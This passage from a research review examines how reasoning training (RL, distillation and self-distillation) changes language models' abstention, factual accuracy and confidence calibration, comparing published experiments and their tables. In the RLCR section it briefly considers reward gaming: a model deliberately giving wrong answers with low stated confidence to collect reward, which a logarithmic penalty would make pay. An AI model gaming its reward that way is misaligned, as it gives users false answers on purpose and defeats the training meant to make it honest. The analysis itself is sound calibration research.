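The reasoning models' stated confidence was slightly lower on these extra questions. As before, adding accuracy to calibration error gives an upper limit on average confidence. The limit is 75% on the extra questions and 82% on the shared ones for the distilled 32B model, and 69% and 77% for the RL-trained model. Both models may have had some information about which questions were harder for them, but it rarely led them to decline to answer.

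### A habit that distillation removes

The distilled Qwen models started from base models, so they might never have learned to abstain. Zeng and colleagues checked this with two distilled models that started from instruct versions. OpenThinker2-32B left 43 questions unattempted, compared with 2,492 for the 32B instruct model, and DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B left 78, compared with 1,107 for its instruct counterpart. Training on reasoning traces seems to remove an existing tendency to abstain.

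DeepSeek-R1's two Qwen students may have copied its willingness to answer. R1 left 81 SimpleQA questions unattempted, close to the students' 76 and 102, but it got 29.7% of the questions right while they got 7.3% and 5.7%. This fits Schulman's prediction that a student will learn to answer whenever its teacher could, although we can't tell from the counts alone where the students got the habit.

These results are a problem for both hypotheses. If competence drove abstention, the 32B instruct and distilled models should have declined similar numbers of questions, since they were almost equally accurate on the questions both attempted. If on-policy training were enough to increase abstention, DeepCoder and Skywork should have declined more questions than their distilled parents. But a plain right-or-wrong reward never favours abstaining, and the parents abstained so rarely that RL had little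 abstention to reinforce.

The prompt complicates the comparison because it asked for a "best guess" and a confidence score without offering the option of declining. An instruct model that said "I don't know" was therefore disregarding part of its instructions, and the reasoning models may simply have followed the instructions more closely. The format can matter a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 declined under 2% of the questions here, but withdrew more than 90% of its answers when Cacioli asked it to keep or withdraw each one. The counts show a large change in behaviour under one prompt, but they don't establish that the models lost the underlying knowledge.

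Reasoning training does not always reduce abstention. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that o1, an early reasoning model, declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to identify the cause.

### Factual accuracy without distillation

DeepCoder and Skywork began as distilled models, so their results don't isolate the effect of RL. Yu and colleagues review a study that tested 12 reasoning models, including three trained only with RL, against their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. All four models given supervised training and then RL improved on both sets. The three RL-only models got worse on TriviaQA, and most of the RL-only and distilled models declined across the two sets.

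On-policy training alone therefore does not make a model more reliable about facts. Yu and colleagues point out that the pairs differ in data, rewards and optimisation all at once, so the results do not show that supervised training and RL are harmful separately but helpful together. In Zeng and colleagues' pairs, which come closer to isolating RL, RL after distillation changed accuracy on both factual sets by about half a point or less. The gains in the four full pipelines may come from other parts of those pipelines, such as better supervised data or rewards for general helpfulness.

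Some of the declines are small or uneven. Qwen3-14B fell from 7.8% to 5.2% on SimpleQA but rose from 60.6% to 62.3% on TriviaQA, so its average dropped by 0.4 points. The comparison classed the model as trained by supervision alone, although its training included on-policy distillation.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of self-knowledge. A score can fall because a model has lost access to a fact, guesses more, or never finishes its answer. In the same comparison, a judge model classified 17.8% of the wrong SimpleQA outputs from DeepMath-Zero, an RL-only model, as repeating the same faulty reasoning, sometimes until the model ran out of space. The figure was 5.6% for GLM-Z1-32B, which had supervised training and then RL. Getting stuck in a loop is a different failure from confidently asserting something false.

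The comparison measured calibration more directly by asking each TriviaQA question ten times. It took a model's confidence to be the share of attempts that agreed on the most common answer. If seven attempts out of ten gave the same answer, the confidence was 0.7. This method needs no statement from the model about how sure it is. The calibration errors (ECE) were:

| Model | Training | Before | After |
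|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | Supervised, then RL | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 14B | Distillation | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | Includes on-policy distillation | 0.110 | 0.183 |

The rise for DeepMath-Zero matches the sharpening argument's prediction for facts that a model has not learned. The ordinary distilled model worsened only slightly, while Qwen3-14B, which had been trained on its own output, worsened the most. One or two models for each kind of training are too few to rank the methods, but these figures do not support the idea that training a model on its own output alone improves its calibration.

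### Whether the uncertainty is still there

A model might answer too readily while its activations still contain a good estimate of whether it is right. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeats a claim from the same comparison that incomplete pipelines also damage this internal information. If that were true, changing the prompt could not recover the lost self-knowledge.

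The evidence comes from probes. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier on the activations at the last token of a TriviaQA question, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then tested it on a held-out fifth of the questions:

| Model | Training | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | Supervised, then RL | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Supervised, then RL | 61.1% | 65.1% |
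| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 54.5% | 34.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | Distillation | 63.2% | 47.2% |

The last three results are too low to support the claim. The probe can only output "right" or "wrong", so a probe that learned nothing could still score at least 50% by always giving the more common answer. A score of 15.5% is far below that, and reversing every prediction of that probe would make it 84.5% accurate.

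The probe scores may simply reflect how often each model answers correctly. If a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions right, a probe that always predicts "right" scores 20%, the same as the model's accuracy, whatever the model's activations contain. Nearly all of the probe scores in the comparison equal the same models' accuracy on TriviaQA. The table therefore seems to show again that some models became less accurate, so it is not evidence that they lost information about their uncertainty.

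A better test would report the probe's AUROC, which does not reward a constant answer, and compare models on questions they answer correctly at the same rate. Xi and colleagues' probes were much better calibrated, which suggests that reasoning models can hold more information than their outputs express, but those experiments did not compare RL-only models with distilled ones.

### Why another comparison found more errors after RL

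Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models and found more factual errors after RL and after distillation, even in DeepSeek-R1, which had supervised training before RL. This conflicts with the more optimistic 12-pair comparison, and Hu and colleagues treat the disagreement as unresolved.

Li and Ng used three tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions, and HalluQA is a Chinese test scored in a similar way. HaluEval-QA shows a question with two candidate answers and asks which is correct. Higher scores are better:

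| Models compared | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → distilled 8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → distilled 7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Four of Li and Ng's six pairs compare an instruct model with a distilled one, so they provide no evidence about RL. The 12-pair comparison, like Li and Ng's, found that most distilled models got worse.

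The real conflict is over models with both kinds of training, whose results depend on the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 scores below DeepSeek-V3 on all three of Li and Ng's tests, but Zeng and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more accurate on SimpleQA (29.7% to 21.4%). The scoring rules could explain part of this difference. TruthfulQA accepts any answer that asserts nothing false, including a refusal, while accuracy on SimpleQA gives no credit for refusals. A model that knows more but declines to answer less often, as DeepSeek-R1 does, could therefore score higher on SimpleQA and lower on TruthfulQA.

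That explanation does not work for HaluEval-QA, where the model has to choose one of two answers. Random guessing would score about 50%, but the distilled models scored between 12% and 34% on 10,000 questions, which is too low to result from missing knowledge alone. Either these models systematically preferred the false answer, or many of their responses failed for another reason, such as not giving the answer in the required form. Until someone separates these possibilities, the HaluEval-QA scores are poor evidence about what the models know.

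Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. In the next most common type of error, the reasoning was correct but the final answer did not match it. Because the sample includes only questions that R1 got wrong, it cannot show how often long reasoning corrected V3's errors.

Their results also allow a rough comparison of RL with distillation at similar ability, and RL shows no consistent advantage. QwQ-32B, which was trained with RL, scored 89.8% on MATH-500, while DeepSeek's distilled 32B model scored 94.3%. QwQ-32B scored higher on TruthfulQA (23.2% to 19.7%) but lower on HaluEval-QA (29.6% to 33.5%) and HalluQA (23.7% to 26.9%).

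Li and Ng then changed the reward. For 2,000 training questions with supporting Wikipedia passages, a checking model judged whether the passages supported or contradicted each sentence of the reasoning. Training encouraged supported sentences and discouraged contradicted ones, even when this conflicted with the final-answer score. The training data also included 8,000 mathematics problems. The Qwen2.5-7B base model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500. RL can evidently improve reasoning and truthfulness together if the feedback covers both. But the feedback was about the world rather than the model's own knowledge, and a model can learn to make fewer false statements without learning which facts it lacks.

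### Rewarding "I don't know"

In controlled experiments, abstention depends strongly on what RL rewards. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems using PPO, an older RL algorithm. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. After ordinary RL, all four declined fewer unanswerable questions than before.

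They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made mostly by deleting or blurring a necessary condition, and rewarded the models for declining these. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions each model declined after ordinary RL and after RL with the mixed data:

| Model | Mathematical word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
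| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The two versions of the training differed in whether an abstention could ever earn a reward. Both were on-policy and used the same algorithm, so practice on the model's own output cannot explain the difference in results. Competence is not a sufficient explanation either, because the 1.5B model matched Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, at 70%, but barely learned to decline the mathematical problems.

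The high abstention rates on factual questions call for caution, because nobody could answer these questions (e.g. "where are all aliens located?") and all of the answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question would therefore have scored 100% on them without losing anything on the other tests. Even in mathematics, scores fell somewhat, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropping from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

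Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also rewarded a model for explaining what information was missing from an unanswerable question. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,600 examples, some of which showed it how to abstain, and then applied GRPO. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.3, and correctly identifying the missing information earned another 0.7. The resulting model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1.

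Neither experiment rewards exactly the knowledge at issue here, because any careful reader could notice a missing condition. The two rewards also differ in how much they encourage a model to use information about its own ability. Let *u* be the chance that a question is unanswerable and *p* the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Shi and colleagues give 0 for both a wrong answer and a needless abstention, so abstaining pays when:

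$$u > (1-u)\,p$$

Liang and colleagues subtract a point for abstaining on an answerable question, to discourage underconfidence. Even if the model always explains its abstentions correctly, abstaining then pays only when:

$$u - (1-u) > (1-u)\,p$$

Suppose a question has a 10% chance of being unanswerable and the model would solve it 5% of the time if it were answerable. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, the expected reward is 0.1 for abstaining and 0.045 for answering, so a model that can estimate its low chance of success should abstain. Under Liang and colleagues' reward, the expected reward for abstaining is −0.8, so the model should guess. *Abstain-R1* may therefore be good at detecting defective questions without being any better at recognising the limits of its own ability.

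Yu and colleagues find reasonable support for the general idea that rewards favour answering, but they say the decisive experiment has yet to be run. It would start from one base model, assign different rewards at random, hold the data and amount of training fixed, and measure both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. Adding a group of models trained by supervision to decline questions they had failed would show whether a model needs RL to learn when to abstain, or only feedback on its own results.

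## Controlled training runs on stated confidence

Several teams have trained one starting model in different ways and compared the stated confidence of the resulting models. These experiments suggest that stated confidence depends mainly on what training teaches the model to report, and much less on who wrote the text it trains on. None compares RL with ordinary distillation from a stronger model, so they suggest possible causes of a difference between released models but do not measure it.

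### Three methods on the same data

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised training (SFT), GRPO and DPO, for 1,600 steps each, on the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmarks. On four benchmarks, the model picks a label, and its confidence is the probability of that label divided by the total probability of all the labels. On the other three (GSM8K, and TriviaQA with and without supporting documents), the model writes an answer and then says whether it is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Both measures use token probabilities, so the model never states its confidence as a number.

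| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC, three self-judged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.822 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.910 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.851 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.777 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their averages support this only for DPO, and only for discrimination. GRPO left the overall AUROC almost unchanged and lowered ECE by 0.028. Most of that drop matches its 2.4-point gain in accuracy.

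The success of SFT doesn't show that distillation works, because no teacher model was involved. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the model trained on its own correct answers, generated before training began. This raised GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the benchmark's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%. For the four labelling tasks, the model trained on the benchmarks' correct labels.

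All three methods also trained self-evaluation directly. The data included the model's right and wrong answers, each labeled with the correct verdict, "Yes" or "No". SFT trained the model to write that verdict, and GRPO gave a reward of 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for the other. The verdicts are a student-grounded target for all three methods, so the methods differ in how they score the same information.

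The maximum-likelihood argument predicts graded probabilities of "Yes" after SFT and, under a right-or-wrong reward, a sharp switch to "Yes" where half the answers are right. Both effects are visible on TriviaQA without documents. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups, and the middle ones look like this:

| Group, from least confident | Starting model: confidence (accuracy) | SFT | GRPO |
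|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.23 (24%) | 0.23 (15%) | 0.00 (17%) |
| 4th | 0.98 (34%) | 0.31 (23%) | 0.00 (30%) |
| 5th | 1.00 (45%) | 0.46 (44%) | 0.01 (44%) |
| 6th | 1.00 (59%) | 0.64 (64%) | 0.96 (67%) |
| 7th | 1.00 (74%) | 0.78 (81%) | 1.00 (79%) |

The starting model switched to near certainty when only about a third of its answers were right. GRPO moved the switch to between 44% and 67%, where it should be under the reward. Accuracy on this task hardly changed (54.2% before and 54.4% after), but AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.869, so the model became better at judging its own answers. It expressed this judgment as a yes-or-no decision, with almost no confidence values in between. GRPO also raised AUROC on the other two self-judged tasks, but the overall average stayed flat because AUROC fell on three of the four labelling tasks.

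The lack of middle values is a practical problem. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the starting model went from looking up documents on 25% of questions to 31%, while the SFT model went from 2% to 84%. A user of the SFT model can therefore choose how cautious it should be.

The DPO run is a poor test of whether learning from contrast helps. On GSM8K and TriviaQA, the rejected response was an empty string, so the model learned to prefer giving an answer over giving none. AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.773 to 0.629. A later section covers how contrastive training affects introspection.

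Xie and colleagues describe SFT as repairing damage that RL had done to the starting model. It is uncertain whether RL was the cause, because Alibaba's report on the original small Qwen3 models describes on-policy distillation instead of RL. Xie and colleagues also did not train the model on its own answers without the verdicts, so their experiment cannot show whether the answers alone would have helped. Another team, discussed below, tested this directly.

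### A teacher that has seen the answer

A student may be less well calibrated than its teacher. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) call this the calibration-transfer gap. They found no study of whether on-policy distillation narrows it.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied a related case in which teacher and student are the same network, but the teacher also receives extra information. This is an expert demonstration in the version called SDFT, and one of the student's own successful attempts in SDPO. The student receives only the question and writes an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The teacher then grades every token, including those of the confidence. High confidence is justified for a teacher that has a solution, but the student will not have that solution when it is in use.

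Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about this mismatch. The student's chance of success on a question *X* is μ(*X*), and the teacher's chance, given the extra information *Z*, is μ_T(*X*, *Z*).

The first proposition is that the student cannot work out the teacher's chance of success from the question alone. If *g*(*X*) is the student's best guess, some error always remains:

$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu_T(X,Z) - g(X))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)\bigr] > 0$$

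Suppose the student solves a question half the time. The teacher gets one of two equally common hints, a good one that raises its success rate to 0.9 or a misleading one that lowers it to 0.1. The student cannot tell which hint the teacher had, so its best guess of the teacher's success rate is the average, 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.16. In this example the average is also the student's own success rate, so a student that learned it would be perfectly calibrated. The first proposition therefore does not by itself predict overconfidence.

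The second proposition concerns entropy. If *A* is the sequence of reasoning steps, the student's uncertainty about what to write equals the teacher's plus the information that *Z* provides:

$$H(A \mid X) = H(A \mid X, Z) + I(A; Z \mid X)$$

A student model that gives four first steps equal probability has two bits of entropy over that choice, while a teacher that has been shown which step works has none. Training the student to match the teacher pushes it to commit to one step without the information that justifies the choice. Zhang and colleagues argue that the student then also states higher confidence, but their proof covers only the teacher's entropy. A student could spread its probability over several methods and still be right to state high confidence that it will succeed.

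The third proposition does predict overconfidence. Developers choose demonstrations and successful attempts because they help, so on average the teacher succeeds more often than the student:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)\bigr] > 0$$

If only the good hint remains in the example above, the teacher succeeds 90% of the time. A student that learns the teacher's confidence will state 0.9 confidence on questions it solves half the time. This is Schulman's argument about facts that only the teacher knows, applied to confidence. The student wrote every token in this example, so training on the student's own text does not remove the problem.

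The experiments used science questions and a task in which the model calls software tools. Each cell gives accuracy and then average stated confidence:

| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0%, 89.7% | 49.1%, 97.2% | 80.6%, 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7%, 97.1% | 67.6%, 99.6% | 66.2%, 97.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, science | 33.8%, 83.1% | 45.2%, 88.2% | 63.0%, 94.9% |
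| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, tool use | 54.4%, 91.1% | 67.6%, 98.1% | 68.0%, 98.5% |

Accuracy and confidence both rose in all eight comparisons. Accuracy rose more each time, so the gap between them narrowed, though by less than half a point for Qwen3-8B after SDFT on tool use. Zhang and colleagues write that training widened the gap, but this contradicts their figures. The models were already severely overconfident before training, and training moved their confidence further in the wrong direction.

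Discrimination fell sharply in one case, when SDFT lowered Qwen3-8B's score on tool use from 0.396 to 0.085. Zhang and colleagues measure discrimination as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets strictly higher confidence than the wrong one. Unlike AUROC, this measure gives no credit for ties, so a model that gives every answer a confidence of 1.0 scores 0. Qwen3-8B's drop means it had come to give nearly every answer the same confidence.

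Some of the rise in confidence may be copying. In the SDFT example that Zhang and colleagues print, the demonstration shown to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0". Seeing this number could make the teacher give it a higher probability, whatever other information the teacher has. A run with the number removed from the demonstration would distinguish copying from the other explanation.

Giving the teacher extra information also changes how the student reasons. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, five Qwen3 and Olmo models trained with a better-informed teacher wrote fewer checks, reversals and hedges, even after adjustment for length. Their accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% in relative terms, whereas ordinary on-policy distillation improves such models. The study does not measure confidence, but Yoon and colleagues' editing experiments suggest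 that a student that stops writing these passages may lose much of the information its stated confidence is based on.

### Replacing the target with the student's success rate

The first proposition implies that the best confidence for the student to report is its own success rate, which suggests a remedy. For each question, Zhang and colleagues sample several attempts from the student and compute the share that are correct. They then replace the confidence stated in both the student's answer and the material shown to the teacher with this share. If three of eight attempts succeed, both confidences become 0.375. The rest of the procedure stays the same, so the teacher still guides the reasoning. They remeasure the success rate as the student improves, and about eight attempts per question are enough.

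They compared this method, called CaOPD, with GRPO and with two RL methods that reward accurate confidence, RLCR (explained below) and CAR. Ranking here means the measure without credit for ties:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, science: accuracy | ECE | Ranking | Olmo 3 7B, tool use: accuracy | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.5% | 0.169 | 0.522 | 68.4% | 0.286 | 0.533 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 0.157 | 0.571 | 68.0% | 0.314 | 0.494 |
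| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 0.141 | 0.669 | 67.6% | 0.180 | 0.562 |
| RLCR | 65.8% | 0.143 | 0.546 | 60.6% | 0.214 | 0.541 |
| CAR | 61.6% | 0.151 | 0.645 | 58.4% | 0.230 | 0.539 |

The first three methods are within a point of one another in accuracy on Olmo's tool use, and all three train the student on its own text. GRPO and SDPO give similar calibration for both Olmo and Qwen3-8B on this task (0.304 and 0.298 for Qwen3-8B). Replacing the confidence target lowers ECE to 0.180. Competence and on-policy training stay the same, so neither can explain this improvement.

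The size of the gain varies. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, ECE falls only from 0.157 to 0.141, though ranking improves clearly. For Olmo on science questions, RLCR has a slightly lower ECE than CaOPD (0.229 against 0.241) but loses more than ten points of accuracy.

Greater competence alone did not correct the models' confidence. After SDFT, average confidence stayed close to 1.0 in Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but with the success-rate target it rose with accuracy. The benefit partly carried over to new subjects. After training on tool use, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.599 on chemistry questions with SDFT alone and 0.358 with the success-rate target, which is still poor.

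*Prospective Hindsight* uses the student's results indirectly, by giving extra weight to attempts whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. This helped on science questions, but the benefit on tool use is less clear. With the base method, 41% of the tool-use attempts that the model expected to succeed failed. Zhang and colleagues report 34% to 38% with the extra weight, depending on its strength, but weighting attempts at random gave 36%, so the model's mistaken predictions may have added little on this task.

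### Rewarding accurate confidence

RL can use the student's results too if the reward depends on the confidence the student states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward of this kind, called RLCR. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* the stated confidence, the reward is:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A wrong answer with 0.9 confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer with 0.1 confidence earns −0.01. Such a reward might seem to invite cheating, since a model could give answers it knows to be wrong and collect a near-perfect score for admitting it. Damani and colleagues prove that this does not pay. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward works out to:

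$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so stating the true chance of success gives the highest average reward for any answer. That reward is *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 20% chance earns 0.04.

This works only if the penalty is bounded. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average even when the model states 50% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

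The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO under the plain reward and under RLCR. The questions came from HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs, and in two thirds of cases they had removed one or both of the paragraphs it needed. They then tested each model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
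|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Plain RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the two RL models differ by less than a point in accuracy. Both learned from their own attempts, with the same algorithm, data and starting weights, but the plain RL model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Training on mathematics gave the same pattern, with accuracies of 72.9% and 72.7% but AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.67. On the six other datasets, the plain RL model was also less well calibrated than the base model, with nearly the same accuracy.

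This is strong evidence that practice on its own output does not teach a model to report its confidence, but weaker evidence about what information the model has. The plain RL model never had to state a confidence during training, yet the probabilities of its answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, higher than RLCR's. So on these questions the model had information about whether its answers were correct, but its stated confidence did not reflect it. On mathematics, the token probabilities gave an AUROC of only 0.52.

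In RLCR, the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. To separate the effect of this analysis from that of the reward, Damani and colleagues added the analysis to the plain RL model and removed it from the RLCR model. On HotpotQA, the plain model's ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the RLCR model's rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

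Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier, starting from the same base model, to predict from the question and solution whether the plain RL model was right. On mathematics it reached an AUROC of 0.78, better than RLCR's own judgement. A model therefore doesn't need special access to itself to tell right answers from wrong ones well on familiar questions. On the six sets outside HotpotQA, however, the classifier's AUROC was 0.58 and RLCR's was 0.68. They suggest that a model judging its own work may benefit from the representations it used to solve the problem, though it may also benefit from the written analysis.

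The results depend on the starting model. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model. ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. Before RLCR, Qwen3-8B and two other models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. As with abstention, the models expressed low confidence too rarely for training to have much chance of rewarding it.

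The effect follows from the gradient. Suppose the model chooses among several confidence values, and value *i* has probability π_i and expected reward *u_i*. If η_i is the network's raw score for that value and *J* is the average reward, then:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a solution has a 30% chance of being right and a model can give its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.3. The push towards 0.3, the better value, is about 0.004 if the model outputs it only 1% of the time, and about 0.08, or 19 times as strong, if the model outputs it a quarter of the time.

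Wang and colleagues therefore added a supervised stage before RL. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With a success rate of 0.4, right responses get 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2, which averages to 0.4. They trained on equal numbers of responses at each target value so that the model would use the whole scale. The model learned to state confidence from all the responses but learned reasoning only from the right ones. This stage improved both calibration and discrimination with all five RL methods they tried, at comparable accuracy.

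A similar warm-up helped in the RLCR experiments on mathematics, although DeepSeek-R1 wrote part of its text by analyzing the uncertainty in 500 of the base model's solutions. AUROC after RLCR was 0.78 with the warm-up and 0.67 without it, but the warm-up lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Results differ on whether RLCR lowers accuracy. Damani and colleagues found a loss of less than a point on the tasks they trained on, but Zhang and colleagues found that RLCR scored four to nine points below GRPO. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also finds that existing calibration methods reduce accuracy. It also reports that plain GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 from about 0.88 to above 0.98. But Skywork's confidence appears to have fallen after RL, so plain RL has no consistent effect on how confident a model sounds.

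### Students copy errors in their confidence labels

Xi and colleagues used supervised training alone to teach models to state the confidence that a probe reads from their activations. For each TriviaQA training question, they sampled 20 traces from a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. They scored each trace with a probe trained to predict correctness and replaced every confidence number in the trace with that score. They kept the traces whose wording still fit the new number and used 10,000 of them to fine-tune Qwen3-14B-Base, the base model for Qwen3-14B.

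They repeated the training with other confidence labels on traces from the same model. These are the results on three sets of factual questions that differ from TriviaQA:

| Confidence label in the training text | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (original reasoning model) | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The confidence it originally stated | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Share of its attempts that gave the same answer | 0.236 | 0.753 |
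| Share of its attempts that were right | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe score for the trace | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The second row shows a run that Xie and colleagues' experiment did not include. Training on the reasoning model's text with its original confidence left the student almost as overconfident as before. Accuracy was between 25.8% and 28.1% in every row, so it explains little of the difference in overconfidence.

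A student also learns the errors in its labels. On the 13% of questions where the probe score was far above the share of attempts that agreed on an answer, agreement underestimated accuracy by 0.38, and the student trained on agreement also underestimated it. On the traces where the original model was most overconfident relative to the probe, the student trained on probe scores was within 0.16 of the probe on average, while the student trained on the original model's confidence was off by 0.59.

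Errors that the probe misses also remain. In a separate multiple-choice test, the team examined cases where the model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The probe's average confidence in these answers was 0.67, and no other source of confidence detected the problem either. The probe is also better at identifying which questions the model can answer than which of several answers to one question is right. Its AUROC within single questions was only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B, so much of what the student learns is which questions are hard for it.

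The measured success rate was a worse label than the probe score, even though it was closer to the model's true accuracy on the training questions. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the order of one set of labels with the values of the other. The probe's order with the success rates' values gave an ECE of 0.145, while the success rates' order with the probe's values gave 0.233. Their explanation is that the probe can only pick up differences that the model's activations contain, so the student can learn to recognise them in new questions. Some variation in measured success has no trace in the activations, so the student can only memorise it.

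The success-rate target did even worse on multiple-choice questions. It raised AUROC from 0.729 to 0.783 but also raised ECE from 0.085 to 0.109, while probe scores lowered ECE to 0.023. A student-grounded target therefore does not guarantee better calibration. The student must also be able to predict the target from the information it has when it answers.

### Text source and confidence target

The studies differ in whose text the model trained on and in whether its confidence target depended on its own results. Each ECE below gives the value before and after training:

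| Training run | Text | Confidence target | Student-grounded? | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, SFT | Own earlier answers and dataset labels | Correct verdicts on own answers | Yes | 0.163 → 0.034 |
| Xie and colleagues, GRPO | Own, fresh | Same verdicts, scored 1 or 0 | Yes | 0.163 → 0.135 |
| Zhang and colleagues, SDPO | Own, fresh | Better-informed teacher | No | 0.367 → 0.314 |
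| Zhang and colleagues, SDPO with CaOPD | Own, fresh | Measured success rate | Yes | 0.367 → 0.180 |
| Damani and colleagues, plain RL | Own, fresh | None | No | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, RLCR | Own, fresh | Outcome of each attempt | Yes | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| Xi and colleagues, original labels | Related model's | Related model's stated confidence | No | 0.542 → 0.522 |
| Xi and colleagues, probe labels | Related model's | Related model's probe score | Nearly | 0.542 → 0.113 |
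| Xi and colleagues, probe labels | Own, earlier | Own probe score | Yes | 0.542 → 0.135 |

The figures for Zhang and colleagues are for Olmo on tool use. The figures for Damani and colleagues and for Xi and colleagues come from question sets the models had not trained on. The starting value for Xi and colleagues is always that of the original reasoning model.

Calibration in these runs depends on the confidence target. Three pairs of runs change the target but not the source of the text: SDPO with and without CaOPD, plain RL and RLCR, and Xi and colleagues' original and probe labels. In each pair, the student-grounded target gives a much lower ECE. The last two rows keep the same kind of target, probe labels, but train either the model that wrote the traces or its base model. The model trained on its own text did slightly worse.

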